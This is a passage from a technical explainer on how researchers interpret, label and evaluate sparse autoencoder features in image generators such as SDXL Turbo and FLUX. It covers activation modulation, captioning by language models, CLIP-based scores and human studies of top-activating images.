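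People made all of these judgements by eye, on one prompt, and could see the heatmap and the top images next to the changed image. A stricter test would show pairs of images to viewers who don't know which feature changed.

### How far a change spreads

Surkov and colleagues also measured whether modulation changes only the region where the feature is active. They modulated each feature in images from its top-5% sample and compared the pixels before and after. A pixel counted as outside the active region if the activation of its grid cell was zero, and as inside if the activation was higher than in half of the image's cells. This is meant to exclude weakly active cells, but if a feature is active in fewer than half of the cells, every active cell qualifies. The average changes, out of a maximum of 765, were:

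| Block | Number in the pair | β = −10 | β = −5 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | first | 148.2 | 124.2 | 101.4 | 128.9 |
| down.2.1 | second | 116.0 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 105.6 |
| mid.0 | first | 69.2 | 39.4 | 33.2 | 59.9 |
| mid.0 | second | 32.2 | 18.5 | 15.2 | 29.8 |
| up.0.0 | first | 105.3 | 77.7 | 63.6 | 88.6 |
| up.0.0 | second | 38.4 | 23.7 | 23.3 | 37.1 |
| up.0.1 | first | 125.0 | 73.1 | 68.6 | 98.9 |
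| up.0.1 | second | 26.8 | 16.4 | 21.9 | 34.7 |

The paper gives the two numbers for each block and strength as a pair, labelled "outside/inside" in the caption. By that label, weakening an up.0.1 feature at −10 changes pixels by 125 where the feature is absent and by only 27 where it is present. According to the accompanying text, however, the up.0.0 and up.0.1 features have a stronger effect inside the active area. The caption probably has the two words in the wrong order, because the formula adds nothing to the update where a feature is inactive, and in the sloth images for these blocks most of the inactive area hardly changed. Rerunning the test would settle the question. The later version of the paper doesn't, because it repeats the numbers, the caption and the text, although other scores changed between versions.

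Whichever way the labels are assigned, the two regions differ least in down.2.1, by a factor of 1.2 to 1.3, and most in up.0.1, by a factor of 2.8 to 4.7. The larger number in each pair is also always smallest for mid.0, which is consistent with the subtle effects in the sloth image.

If the first number is the one for the inside, features of down.2.1 still change the rest of the image by 79 to 116, more than the 65 from replacing the block's whole update with its SAE reconstruction. In up.0.1, the change outside is 16 to 35, below the corresponding 40. The heatmaps for down.2.1 may still mark the right places, because much of the network comes after that block and its self-attention layers can carry a local change anywhere.

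Changes outside the heatmap can also reverse the intended effect. In their image-editing benchmark, Surkov and colleagues tried to delete the laptop from an image of a lion sitting at a table, but a laptop reappeared elsewhere in the image. They present this as an example of a frequent failure. The prompt still mentions a laptop, so other parts of the network presumably add a new one. A viewer who compared only the pixels under the heatmap would wrongly conclude that the deletion had worked.

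### Prompts on which a feature has no effect

Activation modulation only works on images that already activate the feature, so the context is always favourable. In FLUX, Shabalin and colleagues instead added a feature's vector at every position in a chosen rectangle of the image, whether or not the feature was active there. The effect often matched the feature's top-activating images, but only if the prompt was already related to them. For example, a feature for anime style changed the image for the prompt "A cartoon" but had no effect for "A person".

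Shabalin and colleagues suggest that a feature in a later layer has little effect unless it relates directly to what earlier layers have already built. Surkov and colleagues explain the up.0.0 features in the same way. If so, the anime feature might be better described as "if this is a drawing, make it look like anime" than as "make this anime". None of the three usual pictures would reveal that condition. The top images, for example, would all be anime drawings, which already meet it.

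Weakening features was harder on FLUX. It worked in some cases, but it could remove only small details and needed much more complex prompts than strengthening did. For their published examples, Shabalin and colleagues intervened in only the first five of seven denoising steps, because intervening in all seven produced visible artefacts.

A failed intervention on a single prompt is weak evidence against a feature's label. It is more informative to try several prompts that are progressively less like the top-activating images, such as "an anime girl", "a cartoon", "a painting of a woman" and "a person", and report where the effect stops.

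### Detecting a concept and producing it

The encoder determines when a feature is active, and the feature vector determines what changes when a researcher strengthens the feature. The SAE is trained without reference to the finished image, so a feature can reliably indicate pavilions even if the later layers make little use of its direction.

In research on language models, Arad and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Xu and colleagues, distinguish features that activate in response to a concept from features that make the model produce the concept when someone changes them. AxBench (Wu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for language models, tests both concept detection and steering, which means deliberately changing a model's output by altering its internal activity.

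*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of erasing an object from generated images. The first was ordinary steering with SAE features. The second used the features' activations only to find the positions that contained the object, then replaced the vectors at those positions with vectors that did not contain it. The replacement gave significantly cleaner results. Cassano and colleagues conclude that a feature with a single clear meaning is not automatically a good control for that meaning.

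The result is a reason to trust the heatmaps, since the replacement could hardly have worked if the features had marked the wrong places. It is weaker evidence of what the feature vectors mean. Replacement swaps everything at a position, including any part of the object that other features represent, while steering moves the vector in only one or a few directions. Replacement also keeps the model's activity within its normal range, which strong steering may not do. A feature could therefore represent part of "dog" even if steering with it fails to erase a dog.

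### Steering with features chosen by their images

D-Scope, a method by Xu and colleagues, provides a larger test of whether a feature's top-activating images predict the effect of changing it. It steers the generator with the single feature whose patches best match a text query. The benchmark places each of 100 target concepts in ten contexts, giving 1,000 cases. The concepts cover colour, material, texture, local appearance, and state or shape. Some prompts leave the attribute open (for example, "a dress" when the target is "red dress"), and others specify a competing one ("a blue dress").

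In each case, segmentation software outlines the target object in the unchanged image. At every denoising step $t$ and every position $p$ inside the outline, the method adds the chosen feature's direction:

$$h'_{t,p} = h_{t,p} + \lambda\, R(t)\, \hat{\mathbf{u}}$$

Here $h_{t,p}$ is the layer's full vector, $\hat{\mathbf{u}}$ is the feature's direction with length one, and $R(t)$ is the typical length of the layer's vectors in unmodified images at the same step. With $\lambda = 0.15$, the vector added at every selected position is 15% as long as a typical vector at that step. Unlike $\beta$, a given $\lambda$ sets the same intervention strength for every feature, so low activations can't explain a weak effect.

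Xu and colleagues used SigLIP 2 to score how much closer the target region came to the requested description. As a reference, they used a direction computed from the model's activity in the original image and in a separately generated target image, without splitting that activity into features. A single retrieved feature achieved up to 86% of the reference direction's gain. That is a strong result for a feature chosen only by what its patches look like, and it shows that top images often point to a feature with the matching effect.

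The figure is also optimistic, because "up to" refers to the best configuration and Xu and colleagues picked the best strength for each case after seeing the scores. If a feature has no effect and its score at each of five strengths varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of the five will still average about 1.2 points. If the reference had the same choice of strengths, some of this advantage cancels out in the ratio, but the gains themselves are still too high. SigLIP 2 also both selects the features and scores the results, so a quirk in how it recognises red dresses could favour a feature at both stages. Scoring with an unrelated network, at a strength fixed in advance on other cases, would avoid both problems.

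Subtracting "dress" from the query "red dress" led to features with larger average gains than the original query did, but these features did not consistently change the rest of the image less. For one feature, raising $\lambda$ from 0.15 to 0.30 nearly doubled the change outside the target region without any further gain inside it.

The benchmark doesn't measure how often an arbitrary feature's pictures agree with its effects. Because retrieval selects the best match from thousands of features, a dictionary of mostly misleading features could still score well if it contained a good one for each query.

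### Images of the change as an explanation

*From Activation to Intervention* examines whether pictures of a feature's effect help people or models understand the feature. It studies DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, which are image-recognition networks and do not generate images, so it needs a separate decoder to turn their internal vectors into pictures. The method scales a feature's activation by a factor $\gamma$ and adds only the resulting difference, $(\gamma - 1)$ times the activation times the feature vector. This is activation modulation with $\beta = \gamma - 1$. The method applies the change to the smallest set of positions that holds at least 80% of the feature's total activation, with a minimum of four positions. It then decodes one image with the feature reduced and one with it increased.

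In the test, the language model GPT-5.6-Terra saw some evidence about a feature and then two new images. It had to predict which of the two activates the feature more, so guessing gives 50%. The paired images had similar overall representations but very different activations of the feature. With 1,000 features and five pairs each, the accuracy for DINOv3 was:

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
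|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top images | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| Top images and images of the change | 68.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% | 71.4% |
| Top and low-activation images | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

Images of the change raised accuracy by one or two points on birds and cars, where features represent subtle properties that tend to occur together, such as the presence of a pattern and its density. They lowered accuracy on ImageNet, which covers everyday objects and animals. For SigLIP 2, they raised accuracy on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 2.8 points. Low-activation images helped more in every case and take almost no effort to collect.

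However, the test favours pictures based on activation, because the task is to pick which image activates the feature more. Images of the change are evidence of what the feature does to an image. Even a small gain here means that they contain information about when a feature is active that the top images lacked. Asking GPT-5.6-Terra to predict how strengthening a feature would change a new image would be a fairer test of their value.

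### From one feature to later ones

Modulation shows that changing a feature changes the image, but not the steps in between. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) traced some of these steps in FLUX.1 schnell. It replaced the SAE with a transcoder, a similar network that predicts a fully connected layer's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. Transcoder features therefore describe what the layer computes, which makes it possible to calculate how much each earlier feature contributes to a later one.

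For one image, Mazur and colleagues hold the attention weights and the set of active features fixed. What remains is a sum. The score of a later feature, before the rule that sets negative scores to zero, equals a constant plus one contribution from each source:

$$\text{contribution} = \text{activation of the earlier feature} \times \text{weight of the path to the later one}$$

The sources also include the prompt, the noisy image and the transcoders' errors. In a made-up example, a "cat eyes" feature has a score of 3, which is the sum of 2 from an earlier fur feature, 1 from an earlier feature for pointed ears, −0.5 from errors and a constant of 0.5. Removing fur lowers the score to 1, so "cat eyes" remains active and the image may still show a cat. Removing both earlier features lowers the score to 0. If each were removed only on its own, both would seem to have little effect.

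Mazur and colleagues found cases in which changing features chosen from such a graph had effects that changing a single feature did not. One involved a colour prior, the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. With the same total intervention, changing features from the graph corrected the colour more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time. The second comparison is relevant to heatmaps because overlapping heatmaps show which features are active together.

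This evidence is better controlled than the sloth study's. In ten experiments, annotators compared pairs of images without knowing which intervention had produced them, and chose from answers fixed in advance. Five of the experiments had three annotators each, who agreed well (a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement), and the other five had one annotator. But the cases came from an exploratory search through about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so they show that such paths exist, not how common they are.

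Each graph explains a single feature at one position and one denoising step, and takes about 40 minutes to compute on a high-end processor. The graphs cover the first 16 layers of FLUX, leaving out three more layers of the same type and the 38 that follow. A named feature in these studies is often a group of two to six features that respond to the same thing. The method is useful for working out why one feature has no effect, but it is far too slow for checking a whole dictionary.

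### Common disagreements and their likeliest causes

When two pictures of a feature conflict, or a picture conflicts with the effect of changing the feature, the cause is often something other than a wrong label:

| Disagreement | Likeliest cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The heatmap fits one object, but the top images show a wider range (3119, light chains and party decorations). | The image contains only one example of what the feature responds to. | Weaken the feature in images with other examples. |
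| The top images share a subject, but the heatmap marks the same place in every image (770, corners). | The feature tracks position. | Draw heatmaps for unrelated images. |
| The heatmap and top images are clear, but changing the feature does nothing visible (2648, pavilions). | Later layers hardly use the feature, or other features supply the same content. | Raise the strength, then change the feature together with others that feed the same later feature. |
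| Changing the feature works in an ordinary image, but its empty-prompt image is abstract (1550, collars). | The feature needs content that an empty prompt lacks, or it fills positions where it is never active. | Insert it at a few positions in a suitable image. |
| The feature works for one prompt and not for another (anime style on FLUX). | Earlier layers have built nothing that the feature can modify. | Try prompts at increasing distance from the top images. |
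| Weakening the feature produces an opposite (3936, blue and orange). | A β far below −1 reverses the feature. | Repeat with β = −1. |
| The change spreads far beyond the heatmap (many features of down.2.1). | Later self-attention layers pass it on, or the strength is too high. | Lower the strength and see whether the spread shrinks faster than the intended effect. |
| The object vanishes under the heatmap and reappears elsewhere (the lion's laptop). | The prompt still asks for it. | Inspect the whole image, then remove the word from the prompt and repeat. |

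## Turning the pictures into a description and scoring it

Even a single SDXL Turbo dictionary has far too many features for people to inspect one by one. Researchers therefore show each feature's pictures to a language model that accepts images and ask it for a short caption. They then score both the captions and the features.

### How GPT-4o captioned the composition block

Surkov and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to caption the features of down.2.1. For each feature, GPT-4o saw these pictures from their collection of 50,000 generated images:

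1. Five images on which the feature is inactive, for comparison.
2. A row of images on which the feature's average activation rises from weak to strong.
3. A copy of that row with a white mask over the regions where the feature is inactive or weak.
4. The five images with the highest average activation.
5. Masked copies of those five.

GPT-4o wrote up to 400 words of reasoning, then a phrase of at most 15 words describing what most of the activating images had in common. It was told that a feature could stand for an object, a pattern, a concept or a place in the image.

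The rising row has four images in one of the paper's appendices and nine in another. Nine is probably right, because the printed prompt to GPT-4o describes a row of nine.

Surkov and colleagues print 20 of the captions. Most name concrete things, such as "Luxury kitchen interiors and designs" and "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". A few are more abstract, such as "Handling or manipulating various objects". None mentions a position in the image, although Goodfire found corner and border features in its own dictionary for the same block. Twenty captions are too few to tell whether GPT-4o overlooked such features. The caption for feature 5114 is "Feature sensitivity focused on sneakers". Only the last word describes the images, but any score computed from the caption's text uses the other words too.

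Surkov and colleagues captioned only the features in down.2.1. They found GPT-4o's captions unsatisfactory for the other blocks, whose features have subtler effects. That leaves 15,360 features without captions, including those in up.0.0, whose top images people could mostly interpret easily. A newer model might caption these features better.

### How much a feature's images have in common

The specificity score needs no caption. For each feature, Surkov and colleagues drew ten images at random from the top 5% of its activating images. They computed the CLIP similarity of all 45 pairs and averaged it. They did the same for individual neurons:

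| Block | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| mid.0 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| up.0.0 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| up.0.1 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

Random images score 0.57, and images generated from the same prompt score 0.89. The features of down.2.1 therefore cover 59% of the gap between these two scores, while the block's neurons cover 25%. Surkov and colleagues also tried the block's main axes of variation, which need no SAE. The first 50 axes scored 0.66 and all of them together 0.58. In mid.0, the SAE scores only slightly higher than the neurons.

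These are averages over 1,280 features, so they are precise to within 0.01, but individual features vary widely. The standard deviation for down.2.1 is 0.10. A feature one standard deviation below the average scores 0.66, about the same as an ordinary neuron.

Part of the gap between features and neurons may come from the sampling rule, which draws ten images from the top 5% of those with positive activation. For a feature that is active on 6% of 50,000 images, that pool contains 150 images. A neuron is rarely exactly zero. If its average is positive on half of the images, its pool contains 1,250, so the ten images come from much further down the ranking. Drawing from the top 150 images for both would be fairer.

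A high average doesn't prove that a feature has a single meaning either. Suppose that five of the ten images show cat faces and five show car fronts. Twenty of the 45 pairs are then of the same kind and 25 are mixed. If same-kind pairs have a similarity of 0.85 and mixed pairs 0.57, the score is

$$\frac{20 \times 0.85 + 25 \times 0.57}{45} \approx 0.69$$

This is higher than the average neuron's score in any of the four blocks, even though the feature has two unrelated meanings. The individual similarities would show the problem, because they would fall into two separate groups.

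A consistent feature can also score low, because CLIP similarity depends mostly on what an image shows. A feature that is active only in the corners of images is consistent, but its images have no subject in common and would score close to 0.57. The same goes for a feature that tracks the left border of the main object, and to a lesser degree for features that respond to lighting or to how two things relate. This may be one reason why mid.0 has the lowest score, since several of its features track positions.

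### How well the captions fit

For the captions of down.2.1, Surkov and colleagues measured CLIP similarity between text and images:

| Image compared with a feature's caption | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|
| Random images | 0.12 |
| The feature's empty-prompt image | 0.19 |
| Images from the feature's top 5% | 0.21 |
| An image generated from the caption | 0.25 |

CLIP similarities are generally much lower between text and images than between two images, so 0.21 is not a bad result. Surkov and colleagues treat 0.25 as an upper bound, since an image made from a caption should match it about as well as SDXL Turbo can manage. The top images' score of 0.21 is roughly two thirds of the way from 0.12 to 0.25.

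However, GPT-4o wrote the captions from strongly activating images, and this score also tests them on strongly activating images, possibly including some of the same ones. The score excludes the other 95% of activating images, so the bird feature that responds to gulls and also to most mallards would score well with the caption "gull".

CLIP similarity is also an insensitive measure of a caption's quality. In *From Activation to Intervention*, GPT-5.6-Terra described 200 features of bird photographs from four sets of evidence, starting with top images alone and adding low-activation images, images of the feature's effect, or both. The CLIP score stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 for all four. A second score, the overlap between the region a description picks out and the region where the feature is active, showed no consistent improvement either. But the descriptions did improve when low-activation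 images were added to the top images, raising GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy on the paper's two-image test from 62.9% to 67.3%. Details of plumage are hard to capture with CLIP, so the score may work better for kitchens and sneakers. Even there, a score of 0.21 mainly shows that the captions have the right topic.

Surkov and colleagues use the empty-prompt score of 0.19 to measure causality, meaning whether a feature produces what its caption describes. In one way it is the best evidence of the four, because GPT-4o was never shown the empty-prompt images. On average, a caption based on when a feature is active also fits what the feature generates by itself.

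The 0.12 baseline is too low for this comparison, though, because it uses ordinary generated images. The empty-prompt images all start from the same noise, which on its own gives a green and brown nature scene, so the caption "Indoor plants and greenery" would partly fit even if its feature did nothing. A better baseline would pair each caption with the empty-prompt images of other features. The scores also have a standard deviation of 0.04, so a feature one standard deviation below the average scores 0.15, which is not far above random.

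### How often the feature responds to its caption

Sensitivity is how reliably a feature is active when the thing in its caption is present. Surkov and colleagues searched 1.5 million LAION-COCO captions for the 100 closest in meaning to each feature's caption, using a small sentence-comparison model. They generated an image for each and recorded how much of it the feature covered:

| Feature active on | Matching prompts | Random prompts |
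|---|---|---|
| Any part of the image | 60% | 6% |
| More than 10% of the area | 40% | 0.3% |
| More than 30% of the area | 27% | 0.1% |

The captions clearly carry information about when features are active, but a rate of 60% means the feature was inactive in two of five images made for a caption's subject. The standard deviation is 32 percentage points, so some features respond almost always and others hardly ever.

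Surkov and colleagues suggest that some captions are wrong or imprecise and that SDXL Turbo doesn't always draw what the prompt describes. The search could also contribute, because it returns 100 prompts even when there aren't 100 good ones, so a rare subject gets some poor matches. And a feature may really be insensitive, for instance because the dictionary splits a concept across several features, as Goodfire's does with cat heads.

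How broad the caption is also affects the score. GPT-4o's caption for the Taj Mahal feature covers all kinds of monumental buildings. If the feature responds only to domed marble buildings, prompts about skyscrapers will lower its sensitivity simply because the caption is too broad. A caption that is too narrow can raise sensitivity. A feature that responds to all monuments could score 100% if its caption is "Taj Mahal".

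Sensitivity therefore needs a partner, the share of a feature's active images that show the caption's subject. Surkov and colleagues don't report this share, but their averages allow an illustration. Take a feature with exactly average figures whose subject appears in 250 of 50,000 images:

| Feature active on | Images with the subject | All images | Share with the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any part of the image | 150 | 3,000 | 5% |
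| More than 10% of the area | 100 | 150 | 67% |

The caption is a fair description of the images where this feature covers a large area, but a poor description of the rest. Of the 3,000 images with any activation, 2,850 show something other than the captioned subject. The exact shares depend on the invented figure of 250, but whenever a subject appears in far fewer than 6% of images, something else must cause most of the feature's weak or small activations.

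### Texture and colour

Two further scores test the idea that up.0.1 is the "style" block. The texture score is the CLIP similarity between a feature's empty-prompt image and the word "texture". The colour score measures how uniform the colour is where a feature is active. For each feature, Surkov and colleagues took ten images from its top 5% and averaged the colours of all pixels, giving more weight to those with higher activation. They then computed how far the pixels were from this average colour, using the same weights. The maximum score is 765, and a lower score means a more uniform colour.

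| Images | Texture score | Colour distance |
|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 0.16 | 86.2 |
| mid.0 | 0.14 | 84.7 |
| up.0.0 | 0.18 | 86.3 |
| up.0.1 | 0.20 | 73.8 |
| Random images | 0.13 | 90.7 |
| Photographs of real textures | 0.18 | not measured |

On both scores, up.0.1 stands out, as expected. But its empty-prompt images score higher than photographs of real textures, so the score evidently depends on something besides texture, perhaps the absence of any recognisable object. The result for up.0.0 supports this suspicion. Its empty-prompt images tie with the real textures, yet Surkov and colleagues saw no connection between these empty-prompt images and the images that activate the same features. An intervention that fails and leaves an abstract pattern can apparently score as well as a true texture feature.

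The colour distance for up.0.1 is 19% below that of random images. This is consistent with features that respond to particular colours, but the measure misses features that always respond to the same mix of colours. For example, a feature active only on stripes of pure black and white in equal parts would have a middle grey as its average colour. Every pixel would be 382.5 away from that grey, so the feature would score far worse than random images even though its colours never change. The tiger-stripe feature, one of the best known in this block, has the same problem to a lesser degree.

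### A describer and a judge on FLUX

Shabalin and colleagues used a language model instead of CLIP to score descriptions. They gave one copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, a feature's top images with the active regions in blue. It listed what the blue covered in each image and then described the common pattern. Another copy, the judge, received the description and a single image, again with the active region in blue, and gave a score from 0 to 1. They instructed the judge to be very critical and to give vague descriptions low scores.

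An SAE for layer 18 of FLUX was compared with a dictionary made by inference-time decomposition of activations (ITDA). ITDA copies its feature vectors from the model's own activity instead of learning them by training, and adds a vector whenever the existing entries reconstruct it badly. The two dictionaries got similar scores, and both did better than neurons on the whole, although a few neurons scored extremely well.

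When Shabalin and colleagues inspected the features, they found a difference that the scores did not reflect. ITDA features mostly stood for general attributes such as colours, textures and regions, while SAE features stood for objects such as hats and faces. The judge assessed only whether descriptions were accurate, and "red areas" and "hats" can both be accurate. Someone who wants to add a hat to a picture needs an SAE, but would have no reason to prefer it based on the scores alone.

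Another gap in the design is that the judge never has to predict whether a feature will be active on a new image. It sees only the images that activate the feature most, and it can see where in them the feature is active. If a feature responds only to red hats, the description "red areas" fits every image the judge sees, because none shows a red car that would contradict it. Shabalin and colleagues warn that their method may pick up simple properties such as colour.

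### Labels without activating images

Goodfire had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet label features using only empty-prompt images. This method needs no image collection, and rare features get a label as easily as common ones. But the labels describe what a feature generates, which may not be what activates it, and Goodfire reports no score for them. Goodfire's staff wrote the titles for the striking examples in its post, such as the Bitcoin logo, and these titles can differ from the automatic labels.

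Labels for action features can be wrong because they are based on icons, which have to include a subject that the feature doesn't specify. Goodfire's feature 4045, for hands on the face in distress, produces paws on a monkey and block-shaped arms on a Minecraft figure, so its label could easily name whichever creature the icons show.

Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, tested a similar idea on vision-language models and scored the results. In these models, a vision encoder processes an image and passes its output to a language model. The researchers gave the encoder a plain white image, added one SAE feature's vector at every position, and asked the language model to describe the image. This resembles an empty-prompt intervention, but the output is a sentence instead of a picture.

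They compared these descriptions with descriptions of the feature's top five images, and with a combined method that shows the top images while also strengthening the feature. To score a description, they had Stable Diffusion 3.5 generate images from it and checked how often such an image activated the feature more than a random photograph did. Guessing gives 0.5. They also measured how well the region named in the description overlapped with the feature's active region, and the CLIP similarity between the description and that region. For Gemma 3, a Google model, the results were:

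| Evidence for the description | Generated image beats random photo | Overlap (IoU) | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| White image with the feature added | 0.675 | 0.211 | 0.186 |
| Top images, inactive parts masked | 0.723 | 0.211 | 0.190 |
| Top images with heatmaps | 0.791 | 0.198 | 0.187 |
| Masked top images, feature strengthened | 0.788 | 0.216 | 0.193 |
| Heatmapped top images, feature strengthened | 0.838 | 0.203 | 0.189 |

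The white-image method alone has the lowest first score, which suggests that Goodfire's labels would improve if Claude also saw activating images. CLIP similarity again varies little, while the first score ranges from 0.675 to 0.838.

The white-image descriptions did avoid a common error in the top-image descriptions, which often named an animal when the feature stood for the background. Ferrando and colleagues found many such cases among the 300 features for which the two methods' overlap scores differed most. One feature was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms" according to its top images and "Dense cluster of thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries" according to the white image. With heatmaps, the error occurred in more than 40% of the 300 cases. Masking the inactive parts of the images cut it to 7.7% for Gemma 3. These features had the largest score differences, so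 the error must be rarer in the dictionary as a whole. The result supports giving GPT-4o masked copies, as Surkov and colleagues did, although GPT-4o also saw the unmasked images and could have made the same mistake from those.

The top-image description usually scored better when the descriptions from the two sources agreed. A researcher can easily run the same check on an image generator by getting one caption from top images and another from empty-prompt images, then setting aside features whose captions disagree.

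### Asking a description to predict

A stricter test is whether a description predicts the feature's activity on images not used to write it. Researchers routinely test descriptions of text models' features this way, using text instead of images. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), a language model explains a feature from marked examples, then predicts which unmarked examples activate it. The unmarked examples include strong activations, weaker ones and random text, so overly broad descriptions score lower.

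Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted this kind of test to image-recognition models. Their method divides each image into a 4 by 4 grid and has one model describe each cell in words. A language model is given the cell descriptions and activations for five top images and infers what the feature stands for. It then predicts the activation of every cell in five other top images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations.

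Across 27 combinations of SAE type, image model and dataset, the average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. It showed no clear relation to the monosemanticity score, an established measure of how similar a feature's activating images are, which closely resembles the specificity score for SDXL Turbo. So a dictionary's features can have similar-looking images without being easy to describe. But this result compares whole dictionaries, and the two scores could still be related among the features within one.

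There is little evidence that people would agree with the new score. In a survey with 16 participants and two features, the correlation between the language model's scores and people's was 0.62 over 14 images, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. Converting images to words before the test also loses information, so a low score may be due to the cell descriptions.

*From Activation to Intervention* measured a similar loss directly. GPT-5.6-Terra predicted a feature's activations either from pictures of the feature or from one sentence it had written about the same pictures. When the pictures included top images, low-activation images and images of the feature's effect, it scored 72.9% from the pictures and 67.1% from the sentence. With top images alone, the gap was half a percentage point. The richer set of pictures evidently contains more information than one sentence can convey,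 which is a good reason to keep the pictures next to the caption.

### Scoring against human annotations

Some datasets come with labels that people wrote for every image, and these allow a test with no language model in it. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, used bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes, such as the pattern on the breast, and everyday scenes with labelled objects. For each attribute, they looked for the feature whose active images best coincide with the images that have the attribute. Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of active images that have the attribute, with recall $R$, the share of images with the attribute on which the feature is active:

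$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

The invented feature from the sensitivity example has a precision of 5% and a recall of 60%, so its F1 score is 0.09. If the feature counts as active only when it covers more than a tenth of the image, precision rises to 67%, recall falls to 40% and F1 rises to 0.50. Unlike sensitivity, F1 falls when a feature is also active on many other things.

A dictionary may split one attribute across several features, so Klotz and colleagues also allowed groups of up to three features, counting a group as active if any member was. Groups matched the annotations consistently better than single features. But all the SAEs scored well below simple classifiers trained on the same image vectors, so the image models contain more information about these attributes than the SAE features recover.

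A feature can match a description by coincidence. If most birds with spotted breasts also have brown wings, a brown-wing feature will match "spotted breast". Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator, FLUX.2, to change only one attribute of a picture, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and checked the edits with a classifier and by hand. After this edit, features matched to "spotted" should switch on and those matched to "plain" should switch off. For SAEs with the TopK rule, trained on CLIP vectors of the bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better up to 2,048 features, but their response to the edits peaked at a much smaller size and then dropped sharply. An untrained SAE showed almost no response to the edits, although its monosemanticity score was close to that of a trained one.

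Klotz and colleagues studied CLIP and DINOv2, which recognise images, but the edited pairs would also suit SDXL Turbo. Generating two images from the same noise, with prompts that differ in one word, gives a rough version of such a pair. Segmentation software can then label the objects in both images, as Tinaz and colleagues did for Stable Diffusion. The main limit is the list of annotations. This kind of test can't score a feature for twilight blur or for the left border of an object, because a list of bird parts or household objects has no entry for either.

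## How far top-activating images tell a viewer what a feature does

Since 2020, several groups have measured how well people can judge what a feature does from its top-activating images. Most of them studied image classifiers, and two of the main warnings come from work on language models. The experiments in which people made predictions used image-recognition networks rather than generators, so their percentages don't apply to SDXL Turbo, but the reasons viewers went wrong mostly do.

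The kind of picture the viewers saw matters. Real top images are the photographs in a dataset that activate a feature most, and their counterpart in SDXL Turbo is the generated images that activate it most. Software makes synthetic images by starting from random noise and adjusting the pixels step by step to raise the activation. A synthetic image therefore shows what makes a feature active, while an empty-prompt image shows what the model draws when someone switches the feature on.

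### Choosing between two images

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) compared natural images with feature visualizations on Inception V1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. It tested the network's own units (channels averaged over the image), not SAE features. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit most and nine that activate it least, then chose which of two new photographs activates it strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

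In the first experiment, ten participants were right 92% of the time with real images, 82% with synthetic ones, and close to chance without any reference images. Borowski and colleagues had included the real images only as a baseline for the synthetic ones to beat.

A second experiment, with 23 participants, came closer to how papers print features. When participants saw one top image and no low-activation images, accuracy was 73% for real images and about 65% for synthetic ones. With nine top images and nine low-activation images, it was 91% and 72%. Surkov and colleagues usually print two or three top images and no low-activation images, which is closer to the first condition. Experts did no better than lay people, and units that looked easy to interpret were not significantly easier than random ones.

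Borowski and colleagues wanted these figures to measure the best possible performance, so they took both new photographs from the extremes of the unit's activation range. If a unit responds to stripes, for example, a person with only a vague idea of the unit can still tell a photograph full of stripes from one without any.

### Predicting the effect of a change

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, gave 323 crowdworkers a task that requires a precise idea of what a unit responds to. They took a photograph that strongly activates a unit of Inception V1 and made two copies. In one, they covered the square that lowers the activation most when hidden, and in the other, the square that lowers it least. The crowdworkers had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Someone who knows that a unit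 responds to a dog's eyes, and not to the whole face, should know which square matters.

| Reference images | Choosing between two photographs | Choosing between two covered copies |
|---|---|---|
| Real top images | 92% | 66–67% |
| Synthetic images | 82% | 67–68% |
| None | near 50% | 60% |

In the easier task, real images added about 40 percentage points to viewers' accuracy and synthetic ones added about 30. In the harder task, both kinds added only 6 to 8. That small gain is even less impressive because a viewer could score 63% without the reference images, either by choosing the copy in which the main object is still visible or by choosing the copy whose covered area had the least contrast. Carelessness among the crowdworkers doesn't explain the weak results, because the two lead researchers took the test themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better.

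The result applies to both photographs and synthetic images. It was particularly disappointing for supporters of synthetic images, who had argued that these isolate the cause of an activation, whereas photographs mix it with whatever usually appears nearby.

A generator has no input photograph to cover, so an experiment could instead use two images generated from the same noise with prompts that differ in one word. That would still test only what makes the feature active. Someone editing images with SDXL Turbo needs to know how strengthening a feature would change a picture, and none of these experiments asked people to predict that.

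### Larger models and less extreme pairs

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) found that larger models did not have more interpretable units. It repeated the two-photograph task on nine models, with 767 units and more than 130,000 responses. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from one million to 400 million images. With real top images, people scored about 80% on every model, though slightly lower on the newest designs than on GoogLeNet, the oldest. Synthetic images helped less than real ones in every model. The size of a generator such as FLUX is therefore no reason to expect its units to be readable, although SAE features might behave differently.

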